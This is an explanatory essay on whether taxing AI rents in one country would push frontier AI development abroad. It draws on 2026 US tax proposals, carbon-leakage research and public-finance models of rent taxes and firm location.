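# Would taxing AI profits in one country push frontier AI development abroad?

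## The leakage argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI development is the research, training and testing that produce the most capable AI models. A few companies, most of them American, do most of this work. If they come to earn exceptional profits, governments may want a share for the public. During 2026, several members of the US Congress proposed new taxes on the industry. A common objection is that a unilateral tax, meaning one without matching taxes elsewhere, may shift research, computing power, capital or reported profit to other countries, perhaps including geopolitical rivals. Economists call this leakage, which occurs when a policy reduces an activity at home and thereby increases it abroad. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking, and its emissions, into another.

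### Who has warned of leakage, and about which taxes

Most of the prominent warnings are about taxes on the inputs to AI, and only a few mention profits. Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wrote in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that AI development "wouldn't stop; it would just shift offshore." Michel was discussing taxes on compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) and other AI capital, and the remark comes right after a sentence about rates near 100 percent.

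*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, goes further. It argues that a tax would not slow AI worldwide and would only send the investment elsewhere. As evidence, it cites the United Arab Emirates' ambitions and developers already scouting sites in Brazil and Mexico. But by ITIF's own account, those developers are reacting to American officials who resist data-center construction, which is a separate issue from tax. ITIF's examples do not include China, the rival that dominates the American debate.

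Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). He too was discussing a compute tax. He also objected that such a tax is blunt because it would raise costs for every use of compute, including drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

The most detailed warning came in August 2026 from the Tax Foundation, a tax-policy research group. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out that two Senate plans leave data centers outside the United States untaxed, so investment may go there and draw other AI investment after it. They would prefer to let businesses write off what they invest and then tax the resulting profits. Michel similarly describes a neutral tax system as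 one that spares ordinary returns on capital and taxes exceptional ones at the same rate as wages. Michel and the Tax Foundation both warn of offshoring, but they are therefore comfortable with taxing exceptional AI profits through the existing tax code. Neither analysis considers whether a special tax on those profits would cause leakage.

Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, makes different predictions for different policies. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes him as predicting that data centers will go overseas if the United States blocks them. In the same commentary, he calls for ending the industry's subsidies, including tax breaks, and predicts that the data centers "will be built" anyway.

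### Rents, normal returns and the case for taxing rents

Economic rent is profit above what it takes to keep capital, people and effort in their present use. The normal return is the profit that investors must expect, given the risk, before they will invest. A rent tax is a tax on profit above the normal return. Windfall taxes and excess-profit taxes approximate a rent tax, since they typically apply to profit above a threshold that the legislature treats as ordinary profit.

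Suppose an AI company can build a data center for $10 billion and sell AI services from it. Investors require 15 percent a year, or $1.5 billion, which is the normal return. The company expects revenue of $12 billion a year and costs of $10.2 billion, which leaves a profit of $1.8 billion. The $0.3 billion above the normal return is rent. A 50 percent tax on rent takes $0.15 billion and leaves $1.65 billion, which is still more than investors require, so the company builds. A 50 percent tax on the whole profit would leave only $0.9 billion, and the company would not build. A 3 percent tax on revenue would also stop the project, because it would take $0.36 billion and leave $1.44 billion.

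Economists like rent taxes mainly because rents are, by definition, not needed to bring about the activity that earns them, so taxing them doesn't discourage it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make this argument in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a primer on how governments might raise money as AI displaces labor. A tax on the normal return, by contrast, discourages people from accumulating capital. They expect the distinction to matter more as wages shrink as a share of the economy and as a few AI firms gain market power. They also argue that if governments could isolate the rents of very advanced AI, tax rates on those rents could approach 100 percent without distorting investment.

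The hard part of taxing rents is isolating them, which a cash-flow tax does in theory. The company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it spends the money, and gets no deduction for interest. At a 50 percent rate, the deduction on the $10 billion data center saves $5 billion in tax, so the company puts up only the other $5 billion. The government then takes half of each year's $1.8 billion. The company earns $0.9 billion on its $5 billion, the same 18 percent it would have earned with no tax. The government is in effect a silent partner, and after covering a normal return on its own half, it gains $0.15 billion a year, the same as under the rent tax above.

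The scheme works only if a company with no profits to deduct from receives the money anyway, and Korinek and Lockwood concede that this symmetry between gains and losses is hard to put into practice. They also raise a problem that seems especially awkward for AI, which is that a high profit after the fact may not be rent. If ten equally promising laboratories each raise $1 billion and nine fail, the survivor has to make an enormous profit for the ten investors as a group to earn a normal return. A tax official who looks only at the survivor will see a windfall, but taxing it makes the original gamble less attractive if investors foresee the tax.

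Korinek and Lockwood's model is also limited as a guide to leakage because it has a single economy, with no foreign country to invest in. If the company in the data center example could earn the same $1.8 billion in a country without the tax, it would gain $0.15 billion a year by building there, even though the tax leaves it comfortably above its normal return at home. A rent tax can therefore push a project abroad even if it would never stop the project from being built.

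### The American proposals of 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a windfall profits tax separately from taxes on tokens, revenue, chips and data centers. Congress has mostly considered the other options. None of the four plans that follow, from Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar, Senator Ron Wyden and Senator Mark Warner, is a rent tax, though some are much closer to one than others.

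Sanders's proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, comes closest. Unveiled in June, it would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company. A firm with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000. According to a summary of the bill, the resulting public fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, at first more than $1,000 per person. The bill also has rules to stop companies from escaping it by changing their legal home.

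A public shareholder gains when rents are large and collects nothing when there are no profits, so the plan most resembles a rent tax. But a half stake also takes half the normal return. This doesn't affect investments already made, but it does affect decisions about new ones, because the tax is less of a one-time event than its supporters suggest. Whenever the company later issues shares, it owes the Treasury an equal number, so a laboratory that sells stock to pay for its next model would give up twice the ownership for the same cash. Korinek and Lockwood see merit in public stakes in AI companies, but they warn that a surprise levy on existing capital looks like expropriation and that governments cannot easily promise never to repeat it.

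Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, introduced in August, is further off. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, and 3 percent of their AI revenue. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund public job programs. A company losing money would still owe the tax, and the data-center example shows that a 3 percent revenue tax can make a project not worth building when it would still be worth building under a 50 percent rent tax. The idea has some support among those who would pay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use.

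The Wyden plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would tax data centers rather than AI companies directly. Operators would pay a low single-digit percentage of the gross receipts of their data centers in the United States. Gross receipts are sales before expenses, so the burden on profit depends on the margin. Lautz and colleagues show that a 4 percent tax of this kind can equal 40 percent of net income at a 10 percent margin and 200 percent at a 2 percent margin. The Democratic staff doubt that the plan would endanger American leadership, given how fast companies are building. They leave open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, but suggest that the country's lead in infrastructure and various non-tax barriers may limit avoidance.

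Wyden would also remove a tax break, and doing so is the only tax change in Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. American companies can currently deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Warner would make AI data centers spread the deduction over several years, except those with a high environmental rating. This does the opposite of a rent tax, because immediate deduction is the feature of a cash-flow tax that protects the normal return. Without it, the extra burden grows with the amount a company invests, regardless of how much rent the investment earns.

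That burden is small, however. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. The largest annual sum, $6.9 billion in 2027, is just over 1 percent of the $581 billion that a few large American companies would invest in 2026, according to a forecast they cite. Some projects may be close enough to the margin for this to matter, but it is weak support for a general warning that AI development would move overseas.

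### Profit shifting, relocation and displacement

"Driving AI abroad" can describe three different things. In profit shifting, a company moves its reported profit to a low-tax country but keeps its researchers and chips where they are. For example, it might transfer the rights to its models to a foreign subsidiary and then pay that subsidiary to use them, which reduces tax revenue at home. In relocation, the taxed company moves real work, compute or its legal home abroad. In displacement, taxed companies stay where they are but invest less than they would have without the tax, and foreign competitors grow as a result.

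*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes two ways a tax could weaken a country's competitive position. In the first, which is displacement, companies stay but face higher costs, cut research and fall behind foreign rivals. In the second, companies shift investment, infrastructure or reported profit to places with lower taxes. This second route combines relocation with profit shifting, which is reasonable for the paper's purpose because the taxing country loses something either way. But the two need to be separated when the concern is which country builds the most powerful systems, because a company can shift profit by paying royalties to a subsidiary in a lower-tax country without moving any AI development there.

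The design of a tax affects which of these a government should expect. Faivre and Cen think the danger of shifting is greatest for corporate income taxes and for taxes on domestic AI infrastructure. A tax on data centers gives companies a reason to build elsewhere, while companies can often respond to a tax on profit by changing where they report it. In Faivre and Cen's account, displacement happens because a tax raises costs, and a well-designed rent tax does not raise the cost of a project that only just earns its normal return. It could still slow a company that funds research from its own rents because outside investors won't fund it. Casar's bill would also give some customers a reason to switch from taxed American services to open-weight models, including foreign ones, which developers publish for others to run. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction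 of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a business that runs an open-weight model owes the tax only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the leakage argument against a unilateral tax on AI rents runs as follows.

1. The tax lowers the after-tax reward of doing frontier AI work in the taxing country.
2. The work can move, or foreign developers can replace it.
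3. It would go to rivals of the taxing country.
4. It would be no safer there, or less safe.
5. Neither one government acting alone nor several acting together could prevent this.

The argument concludes that the tax would make the country lose its position in AI and leave the world no safer, or more dangerous. That conclusion needs all five premises, but weaker versions need fewer. A finance minister who cares only about jobs and revenue can drop the third and fourth, because the country loses the same jobs and revenue whether a data center goes to Canada or to China. Profit shifting follows fairly easily from the first premise, but it moves no work abroad, so it doesn't support the third or fourth.

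The public warnings are almost entirely about the first two premises, and some are much stronger than others. Researchers express the size of the effect as a leakage rate, which is the increase abroad as a percentage of the reduction at home. ITIF argues that a tax would not slow worldwide development, which amounts to a leakage rate of 100 percent. Restrepo and the Tax Foundation say only that development or investment could go overseas, which is compatible with almost any rate above zero.

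## What carbon leakage shows and where the comparison fails

The best-known leakage rates are those for carbon dioxide, which economists have been forecasting for more than twenty years and measuring for more than ten. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tons a year and causes emissions in the rest of the world to rise by 20 tons, the leakage rate is 20 divided by 100, or 20 percent, and world emissions fall by 80 tons. At a rate of 100 percent the tax would only move emissions abroad, and above 100 percent it would increase world emissions. The rate is negative if emissions abroad fall too.

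Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the policy. A Chinese steelworks that would have opened anyway doesn't count as leakage from Europe, even if it opens right after Europe starts charging for carbon. The United Arab Emirates' AI ambitions, which ITIF cites as evidence, count as leakage only to the extent that an American tax would enlarge them.

### How a carbon price leaks

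The most familiar cause of carbon leakage is lost competitiveness. Suppose a European mill makes steel for €590 a ton, including the normal return, and sells it at a world price of €600. If each ton of steel releases two tons of carbon dioxide, a carbon price of €10 a ton raises the mill's cost to €610, which is more than the steel sells for. The mill cuts production and foreign mills take over its customers, which is called displacement. Later, when the mill wears out, its owner may build the next one outside Europe, which is called relocation.

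Carbon leakage can occur through fuel markets without any trade in steel. European plants that pay for carbon burn less coal, oil and gas, so world fuel prices fall and buyers elsewhere burn more. According to Branger and Quirion's *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2013), this channel is generally larger than the competitiveness channel in models that include both. The nearest counterpart in AI is the chip market, where chips that a taxed company cancels could go to a foreign buyer.

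Carbon pricing can also reduce emissions elsewhere. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, International Monetary Fund, 2021) summarizes a 2014 model by Baylis, Fullerton and Karney that shows one way this can happen. The model has two sectors, and only one pays for carbon. Some customers switch to the untaxed sector, which is ordinary leakage. But companies in the taxed sector also replace energy with other inputs, such as more efficient equipment, and this raises the price of capital. The untaxed sector then gets less capital, produces less and emits less. Either effect can be larger, and the same reasoning applies to two countries.

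Leakage can also be negative inside a single company. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) points out that a multinational's foreign plants may be poor substitutes for its European ones. In that case, a European carbon price raises the whole company's costs, so it sells less and emits less abroad as well. An AI company might do the same if its foreign data centers mainly run models it trains at home. Less research at home would eventually mean less work for those data centers.

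At the other extreme, Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, found rates as high as 130 percent. In Babiker's model, a few large producers compete, and their unit costs fall as their output grows. A producer that loses customers to a foreign rival therefore becomes less efficient while the rival becomes more so, which leads to further losses. If the rival also emits more carbon per ton of steel, world emissions rise. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, says the highest rates depend on customers treating different producers' goods as interchangeable, and judges such outcomes unlikely in practice.

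Babiker's assumptions are harder to dismiss for frontier AI. Only a few companies compete, and training a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little. It is less clear whether customers regard rival models as interchangeable. Babiker's result is a reason to worry about taxes that raise an AI company's costs, although it doesn't apply directly to a tax on rents.

### What the models forecast

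Most forecasts of leakage come from computer models that simulate production and trade across the world economy. Branger and Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 modeling studies dated 2004 to 2012. Estimates that assumed no remedy for leakage were typically between 5 and 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pooled another set of 25 studies and found an average of 27 percent, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent.

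These averages deserve only moderate trust, because the two reviews disagree on a basic point: whether models of the whole economy forecast more leakage than models of single industries. Branger and Quirion found that they forecast about 6 percentage points more, while Chen and colleagues found 17 points less. Branger and Quirion's analysis also left about half of the variation between estimates unexplained, even after accounting for differences in assumptions and policies.

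The two reviews do agree that leakage falls as more of the world joins in. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10 percent of world emissions lowers the forecast leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. Which countries join also matters a good deal. One study in their review forecast that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts.

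### What researchers have measured

Much of the direct evidence comes from the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 and covers about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. Each site needs a permit for every ton it emits, and the EU limits the number of permits. Companies can trade them, so the market price of a permit works as a carbon price.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for relocation within companies, using surveys in which 1,122 multinationals reported their emissions by region between 2007 and 2014. The EU's emissions trading system covered 261 of these companies. If it had driven production abroad, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than it did at the other companies. The researchers found no such difference, even in industries that the European Commission considered most at risk. The covered companies cut their European emissions by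 about 9 percent on average, without a detectable increase elsewhere.

A null result may only mean that the data are too noisy, so the researchers also calculated how much leakage they could have missed. In their main samples, relocation within companies could account for at most about 14 percent of the European reductions. Multinationals are a demanding test because they already have plants abroad and can shift work between them. But this method can't detect displacement between companies, such as when a European steelmaker shrinks and an unrelated Turkish one grows.

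If carbon pricing pushes production abroad, the shift should appear in trade statistics. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, compared the carbon released in making the goods that countries trade with what the trading system cost different industries, and found no evidence of leakage. Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used newer data and found some leakage, in the form of more carbon released in making the EU's imports.

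Misch and Wingender studied 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. They used energy prices, which taxes affect in a similar way, instead of carbon prices, which have historically been low and varied little. A 10 percent rise in energy prices cut a sector's emissions by about 5 percent and the carbon in its exports by about 3 percent. Across all countries, it had no clear effect on imports. They then divided the carbon that moved through trade by the fall in domestic emissions, assuming that foreign customers replaced whatever they stopped buying.

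The resulting leakage rates averaged 25 percent. They were highest in small trading countries, such as Austria at 38 percent. A group of 15 western European countries had a joint rate of 15 percent, and the United States had a rate of 7 percent. The American rate is low mainly because exports account for less than a tenth of the carbon that American producers emit. A company that sells AI services over the internet could be much more exposed to foreign competition, so the American rate may understate how much AI development a tax would push abroad.

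Other recent estimates are in the same range. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu studied 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. They found a median leakage rate of about 3 percent and an average of 14 percent, because most industries leaked little while a few, including basic metals, leaked a lot. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, another OECD paper, puts leakage at roughly 13 percent for cement and steel in 140 countries. The highest measured rate that Misch and Wingender mention is about 40 percent, for countries with commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Other economists dispute that figure because the effect of a country-wide commitment is hard to separate from everything else that happened there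 at the time.

The evidence for leakage is strongest for new investment. Chen and colleagues combined 25 estimates from four studies and found that emissions trading systems clearly increased investment outside the areas they covered. Some of this evidence comes from regional pilots in China, where the average carbon price was only about $5 a ton. Companies there also shifted emissions to sister firms that the pilots did not cover. Moving to another province is presumably easier than moving to another country, so a single American state that taxed AI rents would face a greater risk of driving investment away than the federal government would.

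German companies moved less. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports that researchers with access to confidential central-bank data found no increase in foreign investment caused by the trading system among the vast majority of companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe the exceptions as a small group with less fixed capital, which probably made them easier to move.

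### Why forecasts and measurements differ

Europe's carbon price was low for most of the period researchers have studied. It fell from €24 a ton in 2008 to €4 in 2013. Many vulnerable industries also received most of their permits free. Energy is a small share of costs for many companies, and some could pass the carbon price on to their customers. Little leakage under these conditions is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a heavy tax with no compensation.

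The forecasts and measurements also cover different things. Many models include the fall in world fuel prices, while studies of companies and trade mostly miss it. Misch and Wingender acknowledge that this omission may make their estimates too low. Models, however, often leave out investment moving abroad because they assume that capital can't move between countries.

With this taken into account, the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could rule out only within-company leakage above about 14 percent. The average forecast in Branger and Quirion's review is also 14 percent, and part of that comes from fuel markets. The European data are therefore compatible with a typical forecast, but they are evidence against leakage close to 100 percent, at least at the carbon prices of the time.

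Companies' own predictions also raise expectations of leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, in which companies under the trading system were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices might lead them to shrink their European operations. The later data on multinationals show no such shift abroad. This is a loose test because the survey asked about future prices and actual prices stayed low, but it is a reason to give more weight to companies' actions than to their predictions.

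### Free permits and the border charge

One of the two main remedies that Monjon and Quirion (2010) compare in *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS* is to give companies free permits in proportion to what they produce. If the steel mill receives two free permits for every ton of steel, the carbon price no longer makes an extra ton more expensive. The mill can still profit from cutting its emissions, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use. The number of permits must depend on production, because with a fixed number the mill could close, sell the permits and let a foreign mill serve its customers. In the EU, the number of free permits depends on the risk of leakage in each sector, as Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis (2024) explain in *A positive trade-off*.

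The other remedy is a border charge, which makes importers pay for the carbon released in making a product abroad, usually with a credit for any carbon price the foreign factory has already paid. Foreign steel then loses its cost advantage in the home market. In Branger and Quirion's review, a border charge lowers forecast leakage by about 6 percentage points. Some leakage remains in most of the models that cover the whole economy, because a charge on steel does nothing about cheaper fuel on world markets.

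Since January 2026, the EU has applied its border charge to imports such as steel, aluminum and cement. So far there are forecasts of its effects but hardly any measurements. The OECD's *What to expect from the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* concludes that the charge will offset part of the disadvantage for the industries it protects and create a new one for the industries that buy from them. A European carmaker, for instance, pays more for steel than its foreign competitors do. A charge on imported AI services could similarly burden the businesses that use them.

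The EU's charge also does nothing for exporters. A European mill that sells steel in Egypt still pays for its carbon, while its competitors there may not. *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* models two companies, one in a country with a carbon price and one in a country without. The best policy in the model combines a border charge with a refund for exports. The EU's lack of a refund could matter a good deal, because lost exports account for most of the leakage that Misch and Wingender measured, although they also found that imports rose in the western European countries.

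### A pure rent tax does not raise the cost of a unit

Leakage through competitiveness begins when a carbon price makes each additional ton of steel more expensive to produce. A pure tax on AI rents doesn't raise the cost of providing an additional unit of service. Suppose an AI company spends $4 per unit, including the normal return, and has to choose a price.

| Price per unit | Units sold | Rent before tax | Rent after a 50% rent tax | Rent after a $3 charge per unit |
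|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 million | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $12 | 80 million | $640 million | $320 million | $400 million |
| $14 | 60 million | $600 million | $300 million | $420 million |

Without a tax, the company earns most at $12. A 50 percent rent tax halves every figure in the column, so $12 is still the best price. The company sells as much as before, and a foreign rival gets no new chance to undercut it. The $3 charge, like a carbon price, raises the best price, in this case to $14. The company then sells 20 million fewer units, and a foreign rival could pick up some of those sales.

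The carbon comparison therefore fits some AI taxes better than others. Casar's tax on tokens or revenue and Wyden's tax on data-center receipts would raise the cost of selling one more unit, so the carbon evidence applies to them fairly directly. Under a pure rent tax, leakage would have to come from companies choosing another country for their next project or cutting research they fund from their own rents. The counterpart to the fuel channel is also weaker, because if the tax doesn't lead companies to cancel projects, it doesn't free chips for foreign buyers.

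The leakage rate can mislead because it measures the share of lost research that reappears abroad, not the amount. Misch and Wingender note that when a policy barely changes emissions at home, the rate could be almost any number, because its denominator is close to zero. If a rent tax reduces frontier research at home by 1 percent and 80 percent of that reappears abroad, foreign research gains the equivalent of 0.8 percent of home research. A tax that cuts home research by 20 percent, with a leakage rate of only 20 percent, would shift 4 percent. When a laboratory simply moves, its leakage rate is 100 percent by definition, even if no other laboratory leaves. ITIF's implied rate of 100 percent could therefore be correct for relocation even if the total loss is small.

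### The harm from AI may depend on who develops it

A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so economists can subtract the 20 tons added abroad from the 100 tons cut at home and conclude that global emissions fell by 80 tons. This holds even if production moves to a dirtier foreign steelworks, because the 20 tons already include its extra emissions.

AI research has no unit like the ton of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The same amount of computing power could be more dangerous abroad if developers there test their models poorly, secure them badly or answer to a hostile government, and less dangerous if they are more careful than developers at home. The break-even leakage rate, above which a tax that reduces activity at home increases total risk, might therefore be well below 100 percent or well above it.

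Governments also have different goals in the two cases. A climate policy has fully succeeded if emissions fall by 100 tons at home and don't rise anywhere else. A tax that reduces frontier research at home without increasing it abroad also has a leakage rate of zero, but a government that wants to lead in AI will still consider it a failure. Some of what people call leakage in the AI debate is this loss at home, which would be a drawback of the tax even if no other country gained anything.

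### A rent is a cushion, but it can also be a reason to leave

The steel mill earned €10 a ton above its costs, and the carbon price took €20. A carbon price can exceed a company's profit because it is charged on emissions, not profit. A 50 percent rent tax would have taken €5 and left the mill in business.

On this point, the carbon evidence should overstate the danger from a rent tax, because factories with thin margins had more reason to shrink or close than a company with large rents would. A young AI developer still spending its investors' money doesn't have large rents yet, so whether the government also shares its losses matters more to it.

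As the data-center example showed, however, a company that can absorb a tax may still build elsewhere. Many European factories stayed where they were at a carbon price of around €10 a ton, when moving would have saved them little and they had already invested heavily in their sites. A company that could earn the same rent in another country would save much more by avoiding a tax that takes half of a large rent, and the companies that could most easily afford such a tax would save the most.

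## When a tax on rents would make a firm move

How high a rent tax can go before a company leaves depends on what the company could earn elsewhere. Auerbach, Devereux and Simpson (2010), in *Taxing Corporate Income*, separate the choice of where to invest from the choices of how much to invest there and where to report the profit. How much a company invests depends on the tax on a project that only just earns its normal return, and a rent tax takes nothing from such a project. Where it invests depends on the share of its whole profit that tax takes. They argue that in a closed economy, a cash-flow tax of 99 percent would not distort investment, although it might weaken managers' effort. In an open economy, competition from other countries would almost certainly rule out so high a rate.

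The difference arises because a company has to choose one location for each project, such as Canada or the United States for its next research campus. Devereux, Auerbach, Keen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Key Issues in Taxing Profit* that a company with such a choice will probably pick the location with the highest rent after tax. The $10 billion data center could therefore go abroad even though it was still worth building at home.

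### The highest rate that keeps a company at home

Suppose a company would earn a rent of R at home and A abroad. The home country taxes rents at rate t, the foreign country taxes them at rate s, and moving costs M. All the amounts are totals for the years the decision covers, in today's money. The company stays if

(1 − t)R ≥ (1 − s)A − M

and solving for t gives the highest home rate that keeps it:

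t = 1 − [(1 − s)A − M] / R

If a company earns a rent of 100 at home (R) and could earn 70 abroad (A), where the tax rate is 15 percent (s), and moving costs 5 (M), it would keep 59.5 abroad after tax and 54.5 after paying for the move. It stays as long as it keeps at least 54.5 of the 100 it earns at home, so the home country can tax its rent at up to 45.5 percent. If it could earn 90 abroad, it would keep 71.5 after tax and moving costs, and the highest home rate at which it stays would fall to 28.5 percent. The table adds three variations.

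| Rent at home (R) | Rent abroad (A) | Foreign tax rate (s) | Moving cost (M) | Highest home rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 15% | 5 | 45.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 15% | 5 | 28.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 0% | 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 7 | 15% | 5 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 15% | 5 | 41% |

A moving cost of 5 is prohibitive for a company with a rent of 10 but trivial for one with a rent of 1,000. If AI profits become large enough to make a special tax attractive, the cost of moving will matter little, and the limit on the tax rate will depend almost entirely on the foreign tax rate and how much of the rent the company could still earn after leaving.

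Devereux and Hubbard (2003), in *Taxing Multinationals*, work out a fuller version in which a company can serve a foreign market either by exporting, which adds a transport cost to every unit, or by paying a fixed cost to set up production abroad. A cash-flow tax doesn't change how much the company produces under either plan, but it can change which plan is more profitable. In their simulation without taxes, the company never produces abroad if setting up there costs more than 0.56 in the model's units. An ordinary 50 percent profit tax at home, with foreign income untaxed, raises that limit to about 0.82. Based on their equations, the limit is about 0.78 for a cash-flow tax at the same rate, so exempting the normal return prevents only a small part of the shift.

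Other ways of taxing only rents have the same weakness. One is an allowance for corporate equity, which lets a company deduct a normal return on its shareholders' money. Devereux (2012) concludes that the allowance would stop the tax from distorting how much companies invest, but not where they invest.

### What the formula leaves out

The rents in the formula are expected values, and a tax can take a larger share of an expected rent than its rate if the government doesn't fully refund losses. Suppose the home rent of 100 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, a gain of 300 and a loss of 100. If the government taxes gains at 40 percent and refunds 40 percent of losses, the company keeps 60 on average and stays. If the government refunds nothing, the company either gains 180 or loses 100, for an average of 40. The tax then takes 60 percent of the expected rent, above the limit of 45.5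 percent, and the company leaves if it would still keep 54.5 abroad. Governments often let companies deduct past losses from later profits, which helps those that eventually make a profit. But Auerbach, Devereux and Simpson note that governments are reluctant to pay refunds, partly because of the risk of fraud.

They also point out that even a cash-flow tax is neutral only if investors believe its rate will never change. Suppose the home rate is 30 percent today, but the company thinks the rate is equally likely to stay there or to rise to 65 percent once the company has committed itself. The average is 47.5 percent, which is above the limit, so the company leaves even though the current rate is far below it. Uncertainty can also keep a company at home, because it may prefer to wait and see what the legislature does if it can postpone the move cheaply.

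The formula assumes that a company moves entirely or not at all, but a company can keep its headquarters and researchers at home and build only its next data center abroad. If that project would earn a rent of 20 at home and 19 abroad, and placing it abroad costs an extra 0.5, the highest home tax rate that would keep the project at home is about 22 percent. At a rate of 30 percent, the company would therefore build the data center abroad but keep its headquarters and researchers at home.

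Profit shifting can make a company less likely to move. If the company in the first example could report half of its home rent in the foreign country, where the rate is 15 percent, it would stay until the home rate reached 76 percent. A government that stops companies from shifting profit may collect more from those that remain, but it also gives them a stronger reason to leave. Profit shifting can also encourage a move. *Cash-Flow Taxes in an International Setting* (Auerbach and Devereux, 2017) describes a company that produces abroad and sells back to its home market. By charging its home branch an inflated price, the company can shift more profit to the low-tax country, which makes producing there more attractive.

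### Location-specific and mobile rents

The profit from an oil field is the standard example of a location-specific rent, one that a company loses if it leaves. A is therefore zero, and the formula sets no limit on the home rate below 100 percent. Even here, some of the profit may come from unusually good engineers, who could earn a rent for the company on another country's field. A patent is nearly the opposite, because the company could earn almost the same rent from it in many countries and moving the legal rights costs little. If A equals R and moving costs nothing, the highest home rate is the foreign rate of 15 percent.

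Most companies earn both kinds of rent. In the first example, the company would lose 30 of its 100 by leaving, so 30 is location-specific and 70 is mobile. The home country can collect at most 45.5, which is the sum of the location-specific rent of 30, the moving cost of 5, and the 10.5 that the foreign country would charge on the mobile rent.

A government that knew these amounts could set a separate rate for each company, but in practice it has to choose one rate for many. Suppose it hosts two companies, each with a home rent of 100, and the first could earn 70 abroad while the second could earn 90. A rate of 28.5 percent keeps both and raises 57. A rate of 45.5 percent drives out the second company and raises only 45.5 from the first. Auerbach, Devereux and Simpson think it is infeasible to design a tax that falls only on location-specific rents, so they expect governments to face this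 trade-off. They add that the most profitable companies may be the ones that leave.

### Where AI rents arise

Auerbach and Devereux sort a multinational's rents into three groups. Some come from an asset fixed at the place of production, such as a network of local suppliers. Some come from managerial skill or intangible property, which the company can use in either country. The rest come from an asset fixed near the customers, such as a distribution network. A single AI company could earn all three kinds, and Auerbach and Devereux note that governments cannot accurately tell them apart.

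A site with cheap electricity and a grid connection is the closest thing in AI to an oil field, because it is valuable and a company that leaves has to give it up. But the AI company may not earn the rent from the site. If the landowner or the power company raises its price to match the site's advantages, a tax on AI profits will collect little of that rent.

Chips are harder to classify. A chip designer's rent comes largely from designs and software that it could license from almost anywhere, so much of it is mobile. A cloud company may earn a rent because it owns chips that are in short supply, and it could install its next batch in another country. Once the chips are running in a data center, the government could tax away most of what they earn above their running costs without driving them abroad. But part of those earnings is not rent, because it has to repay the cost of the chips. Wossnig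 (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, estimates that frontier chips become obsolete in roughly two to three years, so the owner will soon have to choose a location again.

The most mobile rent probably comes from the trained models. Wossnig argues that the scarce assets are the model and its brand, because anyone can rent similar chips. The developer keeps the model on servers it controls and charges customers more than the model costs to run. It can run copies of the same model in many countries at once, whereas Auerbach and Devereux assume that a company can use its mobile asset in only one country at a time, as with a manager's working hours. The developer can therefore earn money from the model abroad without closing anything at home. If it only wants to pay less tax, transferring the legal rights to the model may be enough.

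Data can be similarly mobile. Korinek and Lockwood list unique datasets with land and radio spectrum as fixed factors, whose rents a government can tax without distortion. This makes sense in their model of a single economy, because a tax doesn't reduce the supply of any of them. But when there are several countries, the owner of a dataset can copy it to a foreign server, which isn't possible with land.

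Customers mostly stay where they are, but this does little to keep the companies that serve them from moving. An American laboratory that moved to Canada could still sell to American businesses over the internet. The rents it earns from customers are therefore mobile if a tax depends on where the laboratory works, and location-specific only if the tax depends on where the customers are.

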